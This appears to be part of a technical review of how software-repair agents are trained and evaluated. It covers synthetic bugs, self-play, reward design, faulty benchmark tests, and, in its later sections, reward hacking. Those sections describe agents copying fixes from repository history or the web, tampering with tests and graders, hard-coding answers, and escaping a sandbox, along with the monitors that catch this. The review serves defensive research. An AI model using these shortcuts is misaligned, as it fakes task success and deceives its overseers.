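Jain and colleagues trained one model on 400 trajectories from real GitHub issues and another on 400 from problem statements and tests produced by their own recipe. The model trained on real issues scored 28.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and the one trained on synthetic issues scored 27.8%. Human developers wrote the code changes in both cases, so the comparison did not test injected bugs. Yang and colleagues found a similarly small difference, with 7.7% for model-written issues and 7.8% for original ones. At least for a few hundred trajectories, a well-prompted model seems to write issues that are as useful for training as real ones.

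Yang and colleagues also compared four strategies for creating bugs. For each strategy, they sampled 1,000 tasks, collected Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successful trajectories, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 507 of them. Training on reversed pull requests gave the highest score, 9.2%, followed by rewritten functions (8.8%) and syntax-tree edits (8.6%). These three scores differ by less than the margin of error, which is about 1.7 points. Training on bugs that a model had inserted on request gave a lower score, 5.7%.

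The inserted bugs may have given weaker results because they lacked variety, since the model that wrote them kept making the same few kinds of mistake. Low difficulty seems a less likely explanation. Most of the bugs were simple, such as assigning two variables the wrong way round, and they averaged 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 9, as rated by a model the team had trained to judge difficulty. But the syntax-tree edits averaged only 3.6, and training on them worked almost as well as training on the reversed pull requests. In a separate experiment with four levels of difficulty, harder tasks did not consistently produce better students. Variety across projects also helped. With the number of trajectories fixed at 700, students improved as the team drew the tasks from 4, 25, 50 and then 100 repositories.

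The least favourable result for synthetic tasks comes from *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*. The Scale-SWE team applied the same distillation procedure to three collections and trained the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on each:

| Training tasks | Source of the bugs | Tasks in the collection | Repositories | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Real | 2,438 | 11 | 54.8% |
| SWE-smith | Injected or reversed | 50,137 | 128 | 54.6% |
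| Scale-SWE | Real | About 100,000 | About 5,200 | 64.0% |

SWE-smith has 20 times as many tasks as SWE-Gym, but its score was 0.2 points lower, a difference of one task in 500. The team concludes that realistic data are inherently more effective than larger amounts of synthetic data. They also had a language model classify the bugs in each collection, and found that SWE-smith had mostly logic errors and fewer problems between parts of a large codebase, such as a function call that no longer matches the function's definition.

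The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of real bugs. Scale-SWE also covers far more repositories, which helped in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. It probably had more trajectories than SWE-Gym too. The procedure makes five attempts at each task, so SWE-Gym's tasks can give at most 12,190 successful trajectories, while Scale-SWE's gave 71,498. Scale-SWE is also partly synthetic, since models wrote its problem statements and agents wrote some of its tests. The results suggest that continuing to inject bugs into the same 128 repositories brings little benefit, but they don't suggest that training on a real bug helps more than training on an injected one.

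All three groups tested supervised training on a stronger model's trajectories. A set of tasks that works well for this may work badly for reinforcement learning, where no teacher supplies the solutions. The DeepSWE team, for instance, had trouble training on both SWE-smith and SWE-Gym tasks.

### One model that creates and repairs bugs

SWE-smith creates its bugs before training begins, so they can't become harder as the agent improves. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead applies self-play to software repair, with a model creating its own training problems. Wei also led the original SWE-RL, but the methods have little in common. The new system runs code during training, and its agent has a shell and an editor.

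A single model plays two roles, depending on its prompt. As the injector, it receives a container with a repository and its dependencies, but no issues and no instructions for running the tests. It must find the tests and write a script to run them and a parser to read the results. It then creates a bug and a second patch that deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. As the solver, the model tries to fix the bug.

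In the bookkeeping library, the injector might remove the line that strips spaces and delete the test for " -3.50". The solver then receives the broken code and a patch that shows the deleted test. This patch is its only description of the problem, because the method does not generate natural-language issues. The bugs used in training are larger than this example and must change a minimum number of files.

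Before the solver starts, a program checks that the chosen tests pass on the original code, that a minimum number of them fail once the bug is in place, and that weakening the tests hides some of those failures. It also checks that every file changed by the bug contributes to it, by restoring one file at a time and confirming that at least one failing test then passes. The program deletes the repository's history so that the solver can't look up the original code, and it restores the original test files before scoring in case the solver has edited them.

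The solver's reward is +1 if all the tests pass and -1 otherwise. The injector's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

| Outcome | Injector's reward |
|---|---|
| The bug fails the checks | -1 |
| No attempt succeeds, or all of them do | -0.8 |
| Some attempts succeed | 1 - 1.8*s* |

When the solver makes eight attempts at a bug, the injector receives a reward of 0.775 if one attempt succeeds, 0.1 if four succeed, and -0.575 if seven succeed. Harder bugs therefore bring a higher reward as long as at least one attempt succeeds. Because the solver is likely to fail all eight attempts at a very hard bug, Wei and colleagues calculate that the injector does best with bugs that the solver repairs about 20% of the time.

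When the solver's patch leaves some tests failing, the system can also turn the resulting code into a new task, which contains both the original bug and the solver's mistakes. The team stops after one such round because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

Wei and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, and the solver had not seen such descriptions during self-play. The gains are well above the evaluation noise, which the team estimates at about 2 points on SWE-bench Verified.

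The team also trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning on human-written or human-curated issues and tests, using the same container images and settings. The self-play model stayed ahead on both benchmarks throughout training. This comparison is more direct evidence about reinforcement learning than the distillation experiments, but all the runs ended after 150 updates, so it is unknown which method would score higher with longer training.

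The self-play model learned from creating bugs as well as repairing them, and creating them requires it to explore a repository and understand its tests. The result therefore doesn't mean that self-made bugs are better training tasks than human ones. A model trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play runs did worse than the model that played both roles, and a model trained only to inject bugs got worse at solving issues.

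The way the injector creates bugs affected the results. Simply asking for a bug worked worst, because the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with reversals of past changes from the project's history worked best. In SWE-smith, which used distillation instead of reinforcement learning, bugs made on request were also the least useful for training, and reversals of real changes were the most useful.

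By contrast, tying the injector's reward to bug difficulty made little difference. A simpler reward of +1 for any bug that passed the checks did almost as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate from a handful of repair attempts is too noisy for the injector to learn what makes a bug suitably difficult.

Wei and colleagues also explain why more self-play might not keep helping. In Go, a player can win only by playing well, but an injector can earn a high reward without teaching the solver anything. It could write a test that fails at random, at whatever rate earns the most reward. It could also hide one kind of bug in ever more confusing code, so the solver keeps practising the same narrow skill. These strategies are theoretical, and the team does not report seeing them in its runs. To guard against them, the team recommends using many real repositories and stopping before the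 injector drifts far from its original instructions.

In *SWE-growth* (2026), the injector and the solver start as copies of the same model but then train separately, each with its own reward. In every round, the system constructs new bugs from the tasks that the solver failed in the previous round. A teacher model with fixed weights also attempts each task, with the same interaction budget as the solver. Its attempts could help distinguish bugs that are too hard for the current solver from bugs that can't be repaired at all. The reward used by Wei and colleagues gives both cases the same penalty.

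## Scoring a patch by text similarity or by tests

The task collections described so far all come with runnable tests, and much of the work of building the collections went into making those tests run. SWE-RL avoids that work because its reinforcement learning reward measures only how closely the text of the model's patch resembles that of the gold patch.

### SWE-RL's similarity reward

The model writes its patch as search/replace edits, each of which gives a passage to find in a file and the passage to put in its place. Wei and colleagues compare these edits with the developer's changes. A malformed answer earns -1. For any other answer, the reward comes from `difflib.SequenceMatcher`, a text-comparison tool in Python's standard library:

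```
reward = -1          if the answer is malformed
reward = 2 * M / T   otherwise
```

T is the total number of characters in the two texts, and M is the number of characters that match. According to the Python documentation's *difflib* page, the tool computes M by finding the longest passage that occurs in both texts, then repeating the search in the text to the left and right of it. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

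Suppose that in the bookkeeping library, the gold patch works out the sign with this line:

```python
sign = -1 if text.startswith("-") else 1
```

One attempt writes the line differently:

```python
sign = 1 - 2 * (text[0] == "-")
```

Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0 in arithmetic, so this line also gives -1 for negative amounts and 1 for the rest. A second attempt follows the developer's wording but swaps the two values, which gives every amount the wrong sign:

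```python
sign = 1 if text.startswith("-") else -1
```

The gold line has 40 characters and the first attempt has 31, so T is 71. The longest shared passage is `sign =` plus the space after it, or 7 characters. Further right, the tool matches `text` and then `"-")`, which have 4 characters each. Between `sign =` and `text`, it also matches a 1 and two spaces. So M is 7 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 18, and the reward is 36/71, or 0.51. The second attempt shares 39 of its 40 characters with the gold line, all except the misplaced minus sign, so its reward is 78/80, or 0.98.

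| Attempt | Behaviour | Similarity reward | Test-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same line as the gold patch | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Different wording | Correct | 0.51 | 1 |
| Swapped values | Wrong for every amount except zero | 0.98 | 0 |

If a model made the last two attempts at the same task, the update would make the wrong line more likely and the correct one less likely. In a longer patch, a single wrong character would lower the score even less. The score can also depend on which text comes first. In an example from the Python documentation, "tide" and "diet" score 0.25 in one order and 0.5 in the other.

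Similarity can still be useful on average, although it works badly in this example. A patch that edits the right function in roughly the developer's way will usually score higher than one that edits the wrong function, and it is also more likely to work. A model can therefore learn from this reward where fixes tend to go and what they look like, even though the reward often scores incorrectly the details that determine whether a fix works.

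Wei and colleagues also tried a stricter reward that gave credit only for an exact match with the gold patch. The average reward stayed near zero because developers' patches vary so much that the model almost never reproduced one exactly. A similarity reward gives partial credit, so even a group of failed attempts usually has a range of scores. A test-based reward accepts any patch that passes the tests, but like exact matching, it gives every attempt the same score on tasks that the model never solves.

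### What SWE-RL achieved without running code

SWE-RL could train on pull requests even from projects that nobody can install, so it had far more to choose from than methods that run tests. It selected its training problems from the roughly 11 million pull requests left after filtering, while SWE-rebench V2 finished with 32,079 executable tasks.

Training started from Llama-3.3-70B and ran for 1,600 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 patches for each of 32 problems, for a total of about 819,000 patches over the whole run. If each test run took one minute, testing them all would take about 13,700 machine-hours, not counting the work of building the environments.

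The resulting model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, which Wei and colleagues believed was the best result at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. However, R2E-Gym lists this result as Best@500, and ranking the 500 patches with model-written tests required running code. The 41.0% therefore combines what the model learned from text similarity with a large search guided by tests.

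The repair-only comparison from the first section (34.8% against 29.6%) is better evidence of the training's effect, because neither file search nor selection affected the result. The copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 26 more of the 500 issues than the copy trained by supervised learning. It also improved on five kinds of task outside issue repair, including mathematics. Text similarity can therefore be a usable reward. But neither copy learned from test results, so the comparison does not show how much the model would have gained from a reward based on tests.

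The main weakness of Wei and colleagues' reward, which they acknowledge, is that it compares wording instead of behaviour. It therefore penalises solutions that are equivalent to the developer's but written differently, which may discourage the model from exploring them. Masud and colleagues recommend test results as the main reward for issue repair whenever a repository's tests are available. They would use similarity only as an extra signal, for instance to rank patches or stabilise training.

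### Wrong patches that pass and right patches that fail

The test-based reward, which Together AI used for DeepSWE, is unaffected by how a patch is worded, but its accuracy depends on how well the tests represent the task. Tests can pass a wrong patch (a false positive) or fail a correct one (a false negative).

False positives can occur without any intention to cheat. Suppose an agent keeps the bookkeeping function's original check and adds a special case for the reported bug:

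```python
sign = -1 if int(whole) < 0 or text.startswith("-0") else 1
```

The new condition handles "-0.50", and the old one still handles " -3.50". All four of the library's tests pass, including those for "3.50" and "2.00", so the reward is 1. But " -0.50", with a space in front, still comes out as 50, because Python converts " -0" to 0 and the text starts with a space instead of "-0". The library has no test for that amount.

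Tests can also reject valid patches. The issue in one SWE-bench Verified task asks for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes, to take type hints into account. The developer's patch added a function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by that name, which the issue never mentions. Many valid solutions therefore fail with an import error before the tests can check what they do, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

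In reinforcement learning, a false negative pushes the model away from correct work. Suppose a task's tests require a function name that the task doesn't state. The model attempts it eight times, and four of its patches solve the problem, but only two use the expected name. Those two earn 1 and the other six earn 0, so the update treats the other two correct patches like the four wrong ones. Over many such tasks, the model may learn to guess what a maintainer would call a function, which helps it pass tests without improving its repairs. If the model never guesses the name in its eight attempts, the computing time is wasted.

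A false positive trains the model to repeat the approach that produced the faulty patch. In the bookkeeping example, the special case gets the same reward as a proper repair, so if special cases are easier for the model to write, it will get the reward that way more often. Some false positives occur because the agent deliberately looks for a shortcut, such as a copy of the original fix, and these need different remedies from those caused by a missing test.

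In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the method used in SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, a false positive adds a faulty trajectory to the examples that the student imitates. A false negative only removes a good one, which matters little if enough others remain. Faulty tests that a team could tolerate when filtering examples may therefore do more harm when they supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

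### Checking whether the tests match the issue

Validation in the construction pipelines shows that a task's tests can detect the developer's change, but not that the issue describes that change. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, June 2026) studies this gap. It divides task quality into instruction clarity (whether the problem statement gives enough information to solve the task) and instruction-test alignment (whether the tests check what the statement requires).

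Several of the study's examples come from issues that maintainers wrote for colleagues who already knew the background:

- The whole problem statement for a task from the CrossGL project is "do-while loop". The tests also require support for two bitwise operators that it does not mention.
- A task from a project called Neet refers to comments in a private Slack channel. The tests look for an integer overflow, which an outsider couldn't learn about from the statement.
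- An issue from PlasmaPy, a plasma physics library, reports that an import fails when an optional package is missing. The tests check physics calculations instead.
- A task from cgbeacon2 asks for code to delete a dataset. The tests expect the developer's exact output message, including a spelling mistake.

The PlasmaPy task can produce both errors. Repairing only the import doesn't change the test results, and an agent can pass without repairing it. In the cgbeacon2 task, a working deletion command fails the tests if its message is spelled correctly.

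To find such tasks automatically, the team used a language model with access to the task's container as a judge. The judge reads the problem statement and the tests, explores the repository, runs commands, and gives separate verdicts on clarity and alignment. It reviews each task three or five times, and the majority verdict is used. Some versions also receive example judgments or the gold patch.

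The team compared the judge's verdicts with human labels, counting "clear" and "aligned" as approval. Precision is the share of tasks approved by the judge that people also approved. Recall is the share of tasks approved by people that the judge also approved.

| Judge | Clarity: precision | Clarity: recall | Alignment: precision | Alignment: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, three votes | 97.3% | 92.2% | 74.0% | 78.7% |
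| Qwen-Max, three votes | 95.5% | 92.2% | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-Max, five votes | 97.2% | 89.6% | 72.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-Max, three votes, with examples | 100.0% | 85.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max, three votes, with examples and gold patch | 100.0% | 83.1% | 75.9% | 87.2% |

The judge is good at recognising clear instructions. Assessing alignment is harder, because the judge must infer from the code what the tests exercise. Even with the gold patch, about a quarter of the tasks it classified as aligned were misaligned according to the human labels. A training set filtered this way would still contain many faulty rewards.

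The differences between the versions are also based on few tasks. The alignment percentages are consistent with a set of 47 aligned tasks, which would mean that seeing the gold patch helped the judge recognise four more of them. Judging is also slow. The version with the gold patch took 27 turns on average, slightly more than the SWE-smith agent needed for a successful repair.

The team then had an internal version of Qwen3-Turbo attempt tasks from SWE-rebench several times each, and grouped the tasks by how often it succeeded. The tasks it never solved included a much larger share of defective ones, while the tasks it solved often were mostly sound. The judge might sometimes call a task unclear because it is difficult, which would exaggerate this pattern. But misaligned tests should produce the pattern anyway, since an agent can't meet requirements that nobody has stated.

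A team that challenges its model by selecting the tasks with the lowest success rates would collect many that are impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill. The OpenSWE team excluded tasks that GLM-4.7 never solved. But such a rule doesn't remove tasks that an agent sometimes passes by guessing a name, so success rates alone can't replace checking the tests.

The team also trained an internal Qwen-Turbo model by reinforcement learning with and without the quality filter. The filtered data gave better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, and similar results on SWE-bench Verified. This supports filtering, but the evidence is one pair of training runs on an unreleased model, and SWE-Bench Pro turned out to contain many defective tasks.

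### Audits of the benchmarks

Many faulty tasks remained in SWE-bench Verified despite its human screening. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault a reviewer found.

The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, as in the pyreverse example; OpenAI calls these tests narrow. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for functionality that the problem statement didn't request. One such task comes from a pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, that fixed three issues with a function for finding roots. The problem statement describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models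 often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. A further 5.1% of the audited tasks had other faults.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, so an agent that failed only those tasks would score 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI published its audit was 80.9%, which means that much of the apparent room for improvement was in tasks that a good engineer could not reliably pass.

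The audit is much less informative about false positives, because OpenAI selected tasks that a model often failed. This is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but tasks with tests that are too easy would tend to have high success rates and so be left out of the sample.

OpenAI also found that models had memorized parts of the benchmark. It used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the approach to elicit memorized details. All three reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

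Remembering a repository's code from training is particularly useful when the tests are too narrow. One task from the Django web framework requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly request. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced the parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A model can therefore score above the limit that faulty tests seem to set, and above a certain level a higher score may reflect better memory rather than better engineering.

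OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task in its environment and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

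As in the earlier audit, some tests were too strict and others enforced requirements missing from the problem statement. Some statements pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. This audit also counted tests with low coverage, which let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers considered this the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. The gap suggests that agents find it harder to notice a missing test than an unreasonable one. An automated quality check of training data may have the same weakness, and would then keep tasks that reward incomplete repairs.

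The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible to pass, no model could score above about 73% by the agents' count or 66% by the engineers' count. Some models must therefore pass tasks that the reviewers consider broken. They may do so because the tests are too lenient, because they guess the unstated requirements, or because they remember the original fix. OpenAI found some memorised material in SWE-Bench Pro, although much less than in SWE-bench Verified.

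The reported rates can't establish that Scale-SWE's training tasks are better than either benchmark's, even though its rate looks much better, with 94% of sampled tasks passing a human check. OpenAI's reviewers concentrated on benchmark tasks that models failed or that a filter had flagged, and in the later audit they could consult the models' attempts. A hidden requirement is easier to notice when a sensible patch has failed because of it.

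### How the faults affect the scores of trained agents

The open agents compared so far score well below the limit that the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified would suggest. Scale-SWE's 64.0% is among the highest scores. Faulty tests probably make these scores somewhat lower than the share of issues the agents can repair, while tests with missing cases make them too high. Nobody has measured how much missing cases raise scores across the whole benchmark, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

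Comparing the same model before and after training is more reliable than using a single score, because the same faulty tasks count in both results. If an agent fails the 82 faulty tasks both times, a gain of 10 points on the full benchmark is a gain of about 12 points on the other 418 tasks. Whatever the starting model remembers from its earlier training also affects both scores. The SWE-Gym model's gain over its starting point is therefore better evidence about training than the gap between it and DeepSWE, whose newer starting model may have seen more of the benchmark.

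Even a comparison before and after training can mislead if the model learns to satisfy badly designed tests. Most of the training collections, like the benchmarks, use tests from merged pull requests. An agent that learns to predict the names and conventions maintainers prefer will pass more narrow tests in both. That is somewhat useful in a real project, where new code should fit the old, but it is different from being better at finding and repairing bugs.

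Very small differences, such as the one-task gap between SWE-Gym and SWE-smith in the Scale-SWE team's comparison, mean little. Results on SWE-Bench Pro need even more caution because OpenAI's reviewers found at least 200 of its 731 tasks to be broken. The self-play model's gain there equals about 57 tasks. The gain may still be real, since the model also improved on SWE-bench Verified, but its exact size on sound tasks is unknown.

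## Passing the tests without solving the task

A test-based reward can reinforce the wrong behavior even when the tests match the issue perfectly, because the scoring script checks only the agent's final code. Suppose two agents submit the same correct patch for the bookkeeping bug. One ran `parse_amount` on a few amounts, found the faulty sign check and rewrote it. The other searched the repository's history, found the developer's fix and copied it. Both earn a reward of 1, so training encourages copying as much as debugging, although copying won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed.

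Reward hacking is earning the reward without doing the task that the reward should measure. The agent actively gets around the task, whereas faulty tests can pass a bad patch by accident.

Hard tasks can encourage copying the most. Suppose a policy attempts a hard task eight times. In seven attempts it tries to work out the repair and fails, and in one it copies the repair and passes. The GRPO update then makes copying more likely and the behaviour in the other seven attempts less likely.

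### Three ways to earn an undeserved reward

The agent may be able to recover the fix from its container or from the network. Task builders usually clone a whole project and move it back to the commit before the fix. This doesn't delete the later commits, so the fix can remain in the container. Copies may also remain in build files or in an installed version of the same package. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes early experiments in which the models took code from the project's history, build files and a parallel source folder, both during reinforcement learning and on the benchmarks.

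An agent can also alter the tests or the grading process. In the bookkeeping library, it could edit the test for "-0.50" so the wrong answer passes, or change the program that runs the tests so it always reports success. Both tricks work only if the grader uses files the agent can change.

Finally, the agent can fit its patch to the tests it can see. A version of `parse_amount` could return stored answers for the four tested amounts and get every other amount wrong. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from using reinforcement learning to train groups of cooperating agents. The task was to write a C compiler from scratch, and the agents could see the test programs. One agent ran an existing compiler on those programs and stored the results in a table inside its own compiler. It scored 1,247 points, while the best compiler written without cheating scored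 289.

### How often agents try it, and whether it works

For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team ran an automated review of Qwen-Turbo's attempts at its training tasks. The team had already removed later commits from the containers and cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it. 60.0% of the attempts passed the tests. The table groups the behaviours by the three routes, and an attempt can show more than one behaviour.

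| Route | Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate | Difference from average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the fix | Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% | -3.4 |
| Recovering the fix | Retrieving solution artifacts | 4.3% | 72.3% | +12.4 |
| Recovering the fix | Looking up an external fix | 7.0% | 61.7% | +1.7 |
| Altering the grading | Tampering with tests | 3.7% | 47.3% | -12.7 |
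| Altering the grading | Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% | -18.5 |
| Fitting the patch | Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | -8.4 |
| Fitting the patch | Writing the patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% | -3.6 |

Five of the seven behaviours were associated with a below-average pass rate, which the team takes as a sign that cleaning the containers had removed much of the benefit of these behaviours. Retrieving a solution artifact, such as a copy of the finished patch, was still associated with a clearly higher pass rate.

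These figures don't show the effect of each behaviour. If agents look for shortcuts mainly when they are stuck, the attempts with shortcuts will come mostly from harder tasks. A shortcut that raised the chance of success on such tasks from 40% to 55% would still appear in the table as below average. For the same reason, the 12-point advantage of retrieving a solution may be an underestimate. Retrieval was rare enough that a 12-point advantage would add only about half a point to the overall pass rate, but reinforcement learning can make a rare, successful behaviour common.

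Some evidence suggests that difficulty leads agents to look for shortcuts. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. The containers had no network access and no later repository history, so there was no existing fix to find. Nearly every model searched for one anyway, and more models tended to search on harder tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui reported separately as a baseline. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answer. That is plausible, but Gui observed only models that were already trained, so the study can't show where the habit came from.

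A model with little practice may gain nothing from a shortcut. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder first by distillation and then by reinforcement learning with test results as the reward. In both stages, the scaffold blocked two commands that display past commits and returned a warning. The team then lifted the block and tested the models on SWE-bench Verified:

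| Model | Score with the block | Score without it | Hacking attempts identified | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After distillation | 57.8% | 57.0% | 51 | 56.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.4% | 58.4% | 28 | 57.1% |

The hacking attempts passed about as often as the rest. Song and colleagues suggest that the models were bad at exploiting the history because they had never practised it. But the drop after reinforcement learning is only weak evidence that the shortcut did harm. The three-point drop equals 15 tasks, and only 12 of the 28 hacking attempts failed. Even if honest work would have solved all 12, that would account for only 12 of the 15 tasks. The rest of the drop must have another cause, perhaps ordinary variation between runs.

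Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the opposite training condition, in which the containers still held later commits. When the team trained Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning in these containers, the model tended to look at those commits to get the reward. The team measured this by counting keywords in the trajectories, a method that also picks up legitimate uses of the history. Gui counts a routine look through the full history as normal engineering, whereas the SWE-Master scaffold did not allow it. Rates of reward hacking from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

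### Leaks in well-known task collections

Zarov and colleagues trained in 147 environments, about a third of them for software and IT. Every one to three days during the run, they checked between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions for suspicious behavior, such as an agent reading the grader's files or downloading code. They also looked for large groups of identical scores, which often mean that a constant answer earns points. For the three best sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the submitted work and examined what it did.

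The audits led to 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories, although many of these dealt with crashes or grading errors instead of hacking. The most widespread leak was feedback. In 60 environments, the messages returned to the agent contained some form of the reference answer, the grading criteria or the names of hidden tests. Several open collections of repository tasks had leaks:

- SWE-Gym and OpenSWE kept the full project history, including the original fix.
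- SWE-smith applied each bug as an unsaved change in the version-control system, which could therefore display the bug and undo it.
- SWE-rebench V2 named each hidden test in its feedback on a failed submission.
- The MiMo coding collection still had the finished implementation on the project's main branch in 519 of 2,698 tasks (19%).

These findings describe the versions the Avalon team used, and some faults may have come from how those versions were packaged. They also don't prove that earlier models cheated. But SWE-Gym and OpenSWE used their tasks for distillation, so if a teacher model copied a fix, the student could learn by imitation to search for answers, even without reinforcement learning.

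### Closing the routes

The usual first defence is to remove every commit made after the task's starting point, and any labels pointing to those commits. The agent can still read the earlier history, which may help it understand why a line looks the way it does. The block in SWE-Master is cruder because it also prevents this legitimate use. Cleaning the history leaves other copies of the fix in place, so Zhang and colleagues also removed build files, installed copies of the target project and parallel source folders.

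Agents may find another way to copy a solution after one is blocked. After Zarov and colleagues had cleaned the repository history in OpenSWE, an audit found that 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the repository or the original pull request from GitHub. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 full rewards came from downloads. A team that looked only at the average reward in these environments could have concluded that its agents were getting better at programming when they were getting better at copying.

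Cutting off the network stops such downloads, but it also stops agents from installing packages or downloading data that a task needs. Song and colleagues left the network on for this reason. The Avalon team instead built a filter, running outside the container, that can allow or block individual sites, paths and request types. The environment can allow broad access during setup and switch to stricter rules before the agent's first command. Writing these rules takes work because they have to suit each task. For example, a package registry that the agent needs for dependencies may also offer later versions of the project the agent is supposed to repair.

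Cleaning the repository's history and blocking network access don't stop a model from recalling a fix it saw in pretraining. Gui considers this legitimate, however, because the knowledge was already in the model.

Hidden tests need separate protection. Several of the Avalon environments had stored them where an agent could find them. The environments now copy the tests into a randomly named folder when the agent submits its work and delete them after grading, so the agent can't read them and fit its patch to them. The feedback now includes only whether the work is correct, the score and counts, which gives an agent less information to use if it gets another try. The project's existing tests must stay visible because a good agent runs them to check that it hasn't broken anything, so an agent can still write a patch that fits those tests too narrowly.

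To protect the grading process, the grader can apply the agent's patch to a clean copy of the repository in a new container. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of separation. If an agent has replaced a system tool or altered the test runner, the change stays in the old container. The grader should also ignore or overwrite any changes to protected test files, since the patch could otherwise include them. Zhang and colleagues isolate and restore such files before grading.

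Testing each attempt in a fresh container takes extra time and computing, and it discards useful changes outside the patch, such as a package that the agent installed. It also can't detect a copied fix, which will pass in any container, or a program with stored answers, because the answers are part of the patch.

Sandboxes also protect outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Zarov and colleagues cite the incident as a reason to study what groups of agents learn from training.

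Any additional check can also be wrong. Some of the Avalon team's protections blocked honest work, which can harm training in the same way as a test that rejects a correct patch. The team therefore recommends measuring how often a protection blocks honest agents before relying on it.

### Watching behaviour during training

Besides trying to make shortcuts impossible, as the defences above do, trainers can look for shortcuts in the agent's work and change the reward when they find one. For Beam, a second model examines the submitted code and the grading program after each pass, and any submission it classifies as a successful hack gets a reward of 0. To prevent shortcuts, Xiaomi's later *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also uses instructions not to retrieve existing solutions and examples added at an earlier stage of training. The team reports that the examples improved the model's alignment.

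The Qwen Team's monitor logs the agent's commands, network requests, file changes and final patch throughout the trajectory, and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request. The team penalizes a match by reducing the reward. Periodically during training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of recent trajectories, mostly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If it finds a new trick that keeps recurring, the team adds the trick to the list.

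The team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without this monitor and tested both versions on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro. The first three rows below are the reported averages, and the last adds the two kinds of pass together:

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
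| Passed the tests without triggering it ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The ordinary benchmark score fell by almost 8 points overall, and from 77.8% to 65.7% on SWE-bench Verified alone. The model that took shortcuts in more than a third of its attempts had the higher score, so anyone who compared only the usual scores would have preferred it.

The rise in clean passes is real, but it doesn't mean that the model became 20 points better at repairing software. The clean score counts every flagged pass as a failure, even if the model could have solved the task honestly, so the score can rise simply because fewer attempts are flagged. Among unflagged attempts, the unmonitored model passed about 65% and the monitored one 61%. The groups aren't fully comparable, since the unmonitored model may have used shortcuts mainly on the harder tasks. The training curves give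 better evidence that monitoring helped. Late in the unmonitored run, the clean score dropped sharply while the pass rate could stay high, and the monitored run did not have this drop.

The same monitor also supplied the penalty and measured the result, so if the model learned a shortcut that the monitor didn't recognise, its passes would count as clean. Separate reviewers, or a monitor not used in training, could check for this. The paper's introduction also credits the team's task-quality judge with these results, but the reported comparison varies only the monitor.

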